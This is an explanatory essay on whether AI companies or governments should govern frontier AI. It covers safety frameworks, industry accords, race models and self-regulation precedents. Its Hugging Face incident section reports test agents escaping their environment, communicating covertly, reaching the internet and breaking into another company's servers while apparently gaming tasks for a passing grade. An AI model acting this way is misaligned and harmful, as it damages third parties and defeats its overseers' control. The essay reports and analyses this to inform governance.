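# Can AI developers be trusted to represent the public interest in governing advanced AI?

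## What is being asked, and who decides about advanced AI now

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can write software, carry out research and work for hours on a computer with little supervision. These companies also write most of the safety rules they follow and help write the laws that will bind them. They make choices for many people who have no say in them, including people who never use AI but whose bank or hospital depends on software that an AI system could attack. A central dispute in AI policy is now whether the companies can make those choices in the public interest, and whether governments would do better.

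A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the leading models in early September, Anthropic and OpenAI came first, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX), the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and Google. The order changes with each release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, also covers Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. In a later Artificial Analysis ranking, Chinese developers led in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. An agreement among American companies does not cover those models.

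### Three levels of decision

AI companies make the first decisions themselves, including what to train, which tests to run and when to release a model. Many have explained how they will make these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. The list includes none from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai.

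In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. If testing shows that a model has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft of the model or filters against misuse. If the safeguards fall short, it must halt release or development. OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included terms under which the company could revise the framework.

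That last feature matters because, in most places, a framework is a voluntary public commitment with no legal penalty if the company breaks it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Some revisions add checks. In April, for example, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Other revisions loosen commitments, and the Future of Life Institute concluded in July that the largest companies had weakened key ones, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

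Companies also set standards together. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company committed to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them and a board committee to receive the results. Trump said that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The one-page text contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*). On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials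 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Unlike FINRA, the new authority would not answer to a federal agency, at least at first. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to find agreement within the industry before the government became involved. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would set rules for reporting safety incidents, decide who qualifies as an auditor and define how voluntary commitments should work in practice.

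The third level is the law, which also relies heavily on the companies' own documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but lets the developer define the thresholds that trigger its duties. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November 2026 that would change this, though they remain proposals. The state would set baseline standards for every developer, require independent testing and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). At the federal level, the major American developers have agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release. In May the center still had no permanent basis in statute (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree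 to let US government test AI models*).

### What "public interest" can mean

Developers' mission statements and government policy papers both appeal to the public interest, but there is no agreement on what it requires, as Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. Broadly, the public interest is what is good for the people affected by AI, and there are three common ways to measure that. One can add up benefits and harms to people's welfare. One can ask what people would choose, ideally after time to consider. Or one can start from rights, meaning claims that each person holds and that neither a large total benefit nor a majority vote can override.

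A decision from June 2026 shows how these readings differ. OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, but the White House told it to wait. Officials feared that the model would help people carry out cyberattacks, a concern that had blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable earlier that month. During the delay, the government approved access customer by customer, and OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim was glad that the government had acted at all but objected that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

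On the welfare reading, answering the question means comparing expected costs and benefits. Suppose that release would bring benefits of *b* a week, that a two-week delay would lower the probability of a major cyberattack by *d*, and that such an attack would cost *L*. Delay is the better choice when *d* × *L* is greater than 2*b*. With invented figures of $200 million a week for *b* and $50 billion for *L*, delay is better if it lowers the probability by more than 0.8 percentage points. Nobody knows *d* that precisely, which is one reason it matters who makes the estimate.

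Voters might not follow this arithmetic. A majority might want the delay even if it lowers the risk by much less, because they distrust the technology or see little in it for themselves. They might also want immediate release, if most of them expect to use the model and few expect to be victims of an attack. Cohen and Suzor argue more generally that a threat to a minority may never attract a majority's attention. Someone who reasons from rights would object to leaving a minority exposed in this way, because a patient whose records are stolen has not agreed to bear that risk for other people's convenience. But the same person might also object to how the White House ran the delay, because a business that officials turn away without published criteria has a complaint about fair treatment, whatever the risk.

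If the readings diverge, a developer or an official can defend almost any choice as public-spirited by picking the reading that suits it. Asking the public directly helps only in part. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, but Cohen and Suzor warn that in such exercises the company usually controls which questions are open and what happens to the answers. Still, many disputes about developers do not depend on which reading is used. A company that concealed a danger to strangers, for instance, would do badly on all three readings.

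### Trust and three tests

Trust is an attitude towards another party, while trustworthiness is a quality of that party, and either can change without the other. A good advertising campaign may raise trust in a careless company, and a careful company may be distrusted because its competitors behaved badly. The White House accord makes each signatory responsible for developing AI in a way that builds public trust, which a company could in principle achieve without becoming any safer. The public needs to trust only trustworthy companies, and this requires evidence that outsiders can use.

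Sincerity is poor evidence that a developer will represent the public interest. Outsiders cannot observe it, leaders change, and people with excellent motives make mistakes. Three more practical tests apply to any actor that claims to decide for the public. Do its incentives match the public's, so that it gains and loses when the public does? Can outsiders check its conduct using information it did not select? Can someone with authority correct it by ordering it to stop, penalising it or replacing the people in charge?

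The tests have support in democratic theory. Cohen and Suzor argue that the public can challenge AI companies effectively only if people can organise, no single body holds all the power, and independent information is available. They add that the prospect of a challenge keeps powerholders responsive, so a strong result on checking and correction can partly make up for poor incentives. A company may fail all three tests and still behave well, but the public would be relying on luck and would have no way of knowing that the company was behaving well. The tests apply equally to governments. An official may want to win an election or please a donor, may keep the reasons for a decision secret, and may or may not face a court that can overturn the decision.

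### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could find and exploit software flaws. An internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes many copies of the models, running as separate agents, which found ways to communicate without permission, reached the internet and worked together on the intrusion. No human had directed them to do this. Their written reasoning suggested that they were only trying to get a passing grade on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded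 this sort of cheating.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and broke into parts of OpenAI's internal network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. So the harm was modest compared with what a similar attack on a bank or a hospital might have done.

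The sequence of events matters more to the question of trust than the damage does. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In early July, the security team repaired an internal service that the agents had disrupted, but the leaders in charge of the repair did not grasp what the earlier signs meant, and testing resumed. The main attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. This chronology comes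 from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report.

Nothing in this record suggests that OpenAI wanted the attack or tried to hide it. The company admitted what had happened within about a day of finding out, and in August it published a long technical report. It also called the incident a "warning shot" and gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, material for their own analysis. But it found out only after the victim's announcement. Good intentions would not have helped, because the company did not know what its own systems were doing.

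The incident also exposed a gap in the law. Rules that apply when a model goes on sale, like the White House's hold on GPT-5.6, do not cover a model that stays inside the company, and Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, and more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition for international coordination on the pace of AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

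### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can identify where a company would gain by acting against the public, but not how often it does so. Experiments and the history of other industries provide outcomes that AI is too young to have, though the analogy is imperfect. An audit compares a company's promises with its conduct, which works only if the promises are specific enough to check and the conduct left a public trace. Lobbying records show what a company asked of legislators, but seldom what it would have accepted. A government's record has a similar weakness, because officials announce more than they enforce. A study of a single company can explain how its internal controls behave under strain, but may reveal little about its rivals. Surveys can measure how much people trust developers, but are less able to measure whether that trust is deserved. Employees who object in public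 have seen things that no outsider has, but they are a self-selected group who see only part of the company, and confidentiality agreements may keep others silent.

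## Theory: what incentives lead companies and governments to do

A company can sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe and still accept a higher risk of one than the public would. Economists explain this with externalities, the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the decision-maker.

Suppose a developer can release a powerful model now or spend several more months making it safer. Early release would earn the firm $10 billion and give its users another $20 billion in benefits, but it might lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would cost the firm $1 trillion, which is everything it owns, and would cost society $10 trillion, including the firm's loss. A firm that counts only its own money will release early if the probability of catastrophe is below 1%, because 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. The total benefit to society is $30 billion, which is only 0.3% of $10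 trillion. So if the probability is between 0.3% and 1%, the firm will release the model early even though the expected harm to society exceeds the benefit.

If the users' gain were instead $200 billion, perhaps because the model greatly speeds up medical research, the total benefits would rise to $210 billion and society should accept a risk of up to 2.1%. The firm's own gains and losses would not change, so it would still stop at 1%, which would be too cautious. In general, a firm takes too much risk when its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the losses. In the first version, the firm received a third of the benefits and bore a tenth of the losses. In the second, it still bore a tenth of the losses but received only about a twentieth of the benefits.

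Frontier developers could fall on either side of this line, but there is more reason to worry about the first. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so once a catastrophe is large enough to ruin it, the firm has no further reason to guard against a larger one. This also limits what lawsuits and fines can achieve. In the first version, the firm's own limit would fall to 0.3% only if it faced a loss of about $3.3 trillion, and it has only $1 trillion to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Many of the people harmed, such as victims of fake sexual images, were never the company's customers.

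Competition can lead firms to release AI too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms release too early when being first brings a large advantage, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Competition can even increase spending on safety, as it does in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). But in that model, the amount of safety that maximizes the industry's profits is still less than the amount that would be best if users' welfare were also counted.

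### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of competition between AI developers. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

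A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much capability matters. When *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, but when it is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

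Take the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose that they have all chosen the same safety level *s* and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning would rise by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

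*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

At this safety level, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). With two teams (*n* = 2), full enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25%. The teams might all prefer that everyone choose complete safety, but each would then have a reason to cut its own precautions slightly.

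The paper also solves the model for teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1, so closer races are more dangerous. The following risks of disaster come from the paper's formulas with *µ* = 1.5.

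| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *µ* = 6 and half enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

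The effect of information about rivals depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add an element of luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their model, competitors who learn that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, while those who learn that they are close cut it to get ahead. Public knowledge is then more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Teams also take less care if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, since each team's precautions then do less to protect it.

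### Whether competitors can slow down together

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose once, whereas real developers can watch each other for years and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, self-interest alone makes them advance only as fast as safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. So information that is harmful when teams choose only once can help when firms can adjust their restraint to what they see.

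AI developers must also trust each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and consider two firms that each suspect the other would not stop under any circumstances. If the suspicion is strong enough, both continue until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if it expected the other to.

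Some models are even more pessimistic. If a disaster would ruin a firm no matter who caused it, and the firm expects its rival to go ahead regardless, staying out of the race offers no protection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that competitors in this position race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Once enough firms have joined, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Fear of disaster can slow everyone down if a rival also has reason to stop when one firm holds back, but it achieves very little if the rival would carry on alone.

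Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates the size of these forces. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A lab that speeds up bears only part of the extra danger and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. The industry as a whole gains nothing from that improved chance, because one of the labs will win the prize anyway. The racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' own joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 6%. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until the labs raced at the assumed speed, so these figures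 are not forecasts. The model does show that companies can race far faster than is good even for them as a group.

Gan also finds that safety requirements are less effective if they don't limit speed. Requiring each lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk of catastrophe only to about 54%, because the labs respond by putting more into capability research. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

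The models differ on whether one company can improve matters by going first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, and when the prize is small they may respond to modest restraint by speeding up. A common rule works much better than one company's restraint. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). But the rule they want may not be the one the public needs. Gan's common rule does not account for any of the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs.

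There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players took unsafe steps just as often with a 60% maximum as with a 90% one, and their general attitude to risk did not predict what they did. In a further, unplanned analysis, players were more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. The players were not AI executives, and they put only themselves at risk. Still, the results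 fit the idea that a cautious person may act less cautiously in a race.

### What governments gain and lose

Governments weigh gains against losses as firms do, but a government that cares about its citizens counts the effects on users as well as on the firm. This is the main reason to expect better decisions from it. If, in the first version of the example, the firm, half of its users and $3 trillion of the possible damage are in one country, that country would gain $20 billion from early release. Its government would therefore accept a risk of up to about 0.7%. That is stricter than the firm's 1% but looser than the 0.3% that would be right for the world, because much of the harm would fall on foreigners.

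Rivalry with another state can reverse this correction. If the government values a lead over its rival at $30 billion, the national benefit rises to $50 billion and the acceptable risk to about 1.7%. The government would then press the firm to release models that the firm itself considers too dangerous. This pressure would help if the firm were too cautious, as in the second version of the example, but here it makes the original problem worse.

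Growth and tax revenue have a similar effect, especially in countries that host developers, because the host receives the taxes and wages while other countries share the danger. Military use creates another conflict, since a defence ministry may want faster progress from the same company that another department is supposed to restrain. The ministry will also want to keep its systems' capabilities secret, which makes mutual restraint between countries harder to sustain.

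Elections can lead officials to accept too much risk, because those who expect to be out of office when the harm appears may give it less weight. If officials in the example without a rival state counted only half of the possible damage, they would accept a risk of about 1.3%, more than the firm would. Elections can also make officials too strict, because voters are likely to blame them for an accident they saw and unlikely to notice a medicine that arrived a year late.

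Past technology races suggest that races can be dangerous even without a profit motive. A laboratory in the Soviet biological weapons programme caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rapidly built up its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

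Even so, rivalry between states does not make a race inevitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or pause. When the states are close and the winner gains a great deal, both race. If losing control of the technology would be damaging enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, under some conditions each state would pause if it trusted the other, and under others the leader would pause but the state behind would race to overtake it. The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, though its evidence is mostly expert statements and opinion polls, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In *The IAEA Solution*, which looks at what rivals could trade, a state that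 is behind sometimes agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it.

A government also has to know enough to act on its incentives. Limits on computing power, for example, can backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer when only a few firms are racing, but less safe when the race is crowded. Officials have to work out which situation applies, and the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, note that research by OpenAI and DeepMind already informs efforts to regulate them. Such input can lead to better rules or, at worst, to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry. Even an honest official who relies on a developer's tests judges the risk from information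 that the developer selected.

A government is most likely to correct a developer when it counts harms that the developer ignores, gains little from faster development, and can check what the developer tells it. A government that depends on the developer to beat a rival state will probably strengthen the developer's incentive to hurry.

### The case for letting companies lead

In a 2018 talk, the AI governance researcher Jade Leung argued that private labs should take the lead in the early stages of governing AI. In her view, states are too slow and know too little. They write rules that assume technology won't change, and because they struggle to judge an uncertain technology, they either overregulate out of fear or act too late and do too little. Developers, she argued, see what is coming before anyone else and can adjust quickly. They also work across borders, while a state's authority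 usually ends at its own.

Leung argued that companies' interest in profit could lead them to serve the public. A company that behaves badly invites costly regulation and may lose customers and staff, and no company can sell anything if society collapses. She pointed to firms that make DNA to order, which began to screen orders for dangerous uses before this became US policy. She also accepted that only states can pass laws, and that outside organisations are often better at checking whether companies keep their promises.

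Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to nearly the opposite conclusion after serving on OpenAI's board, which they left after trying to remove its chief executive. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and need outside regulation, according to Business Insider. *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (Anderson, 2024) reports that they were concerned about how profit shapes companies' behaviour, and they had come to believe that self-governance could not reliably withstand that pressure. OpenAI's new directors rejected their account of events at the company, but the general argument does not depend on it.

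Toner and McCauley have the stronger case on incentives, because each of Leung's mechanisms depends on a condition that a race or an externality can remove. A company will behave well to avoid regulation only if it expects the government to regulate competently, and Leung doubts that governments can. Public anger works best against harms that people can see and trace to a company. Leung conceded that such pressure sometimes fails, and that some companies care little about safety and get away with it. Companies also need a functioning society, but the firm in the example already takes its own ruin into account and still accepts more than three times the risk that society would.

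This criticism does not refute Leung's points about knowledge and speed. A regulator that knows less than the developers may ban something harmless and miss the real danger, and Toner and McCauley's remedy will fail if the regulator wants to win a race of its own. But as one reader of Leung's published talk replied, using the companies' expertise does not require giving them the final decision. A government can set the goals, let specialists write the detailed rules and make a company show that it has taken adequate precautions.

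### Authority to decide for others

A separate objection is that AI labs are not democratic institutions, which would be true even if they governed AI well. When an audience member raised this, Leung answered that one might trade some democracy for speed and better design. But she acknowledged "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve", which is how the public could obtain a remedy if the labs chose badly.

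Erman and Furendal argue that good results cannot make up for a lack of authority. On their view, someone can make democratic decisions for others only if those people have authorised it, either directly, as voters do when they elect a parliament, or through a body they elected. Nobody has authorised AI companies in this way, so they represent only themselves in a regulatory process. A company can still support democratic values by being open about its work or consulting the people it affects, but even faithfully passing on the public's concerns does not give it a right to decide for the public.

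Another reader of Leung's talk doubted that governments have any special authority either, and suggested that a government is justified by the quality of its laws. If so, a company that reliably governed well would be just as justified, and the dispute would again be about incentives and results. People who think everyone affected should have an equal say will reject this view, but elected governments only partly meet their standard, since an American decision to release a model can endanger people who can't vote in the United States.

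The objection allows for private bodies with a public mandate. Erman and Furendal give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with humanitarian law under the Geneva Conventions. They think civil society groups are much more likely than companies to receive such a role in AI. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would begin without a public mandate.

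## Evidence from other industries: self-regulation and paid auditors

The White House accord relies on auditors that the AI companies will hire, and the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would belong to the industry it oversees. Factories in India, American chemical firms, nuclear utilities and Boeing have all worked under similar arrangements. Their results differ widely, and comparing them helps show what makes such arrangements work.

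### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

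The audit system had strong formal safeguards, but plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. The regulator also had real power over the plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study. At such low prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

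The researchers sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported that particle emissions from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and in a narrow band just below it at 73%. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in the band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

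For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, and the auditors knew that this could happen. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution when the central fund paid them than when the plant did, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. However, auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

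The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the regulator used its powers. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit. Plants had little reason to fear an honest report unless the regulator was likely to act on it.

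Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The measured fall in emissions is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. Over a longer period, the engineers who checked the auditors' work might have started to collude with them. The reform cost only about $1,300 per plant, compared with benefits that the researchers tentatively put at $7,300. It would be harder to copy in AI because there is no agreed unit for the danger of a model, whereas a second laboratory can measure the same chimney again.

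### A code without penalties

The closest precedent for a voluntary safety framework is Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, the main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the practices, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

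In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms, using legally required emissions reports from 3,606 American plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and one of the two statistical methods suggested that they improved more slowly. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came from firms outside the programme.

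Poor performers had reason to join the safety code because, as King and Lenox point out, membership made firms look alike to outsiders. A dirty firm could share the reputation of the clean ones and, after an accident, could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Economists call this adverse selection: the people most eager to join a scheme are its least desirable members. The firm could then save money by doing little of the work, because nobody outside the firm checked, which is an example of moral hazard. Firms also had better motives for joining. Dirty firms had the most to learn from their peers, and large, well-known companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

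The comparison could mislead because members might have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. They might also have joined because they expected trouble cutting pollution, in which case slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with this second problem by using a company's other plants. Suppose, as in an example from their earlier draft, that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure in New Jersey should have no direct effect on pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Changes at the Louisiana plant can therefore help show the effect of membership. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership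 raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method also showed a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A plausible explanation for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A voluntary code can help a company do what is already in its interest. If AI developers are similar, their frameworks should do more to prevent the theft of a valuable model than to prevent harm to people outside the company.

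The programme also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm an accident at one chemical company did to others grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the companies had set up a self-regulatory body. This benefit gives companies a good reason to start a programme, but they can gain it even if pollution does not improve. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still advertises its members' record, including an employee safety record in 2024 almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. The figure does not separate the effect of the programme from differences in the kind of company that joins.

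The industry responded to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added outside verification of security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they fit the evidence from Gujarat. The auditors there were outsiders too, and what mattered was who chose and paid them. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, whatever the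 industry, the audited company hired its own auditor.

### Nuclear operators and peer inspection

American nuclear utilities built a much stronger system of self-regulation after a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Each utility had learned that an accident at someone else's plant could threaten its own business. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known book on the institute, refers to this shared risk.

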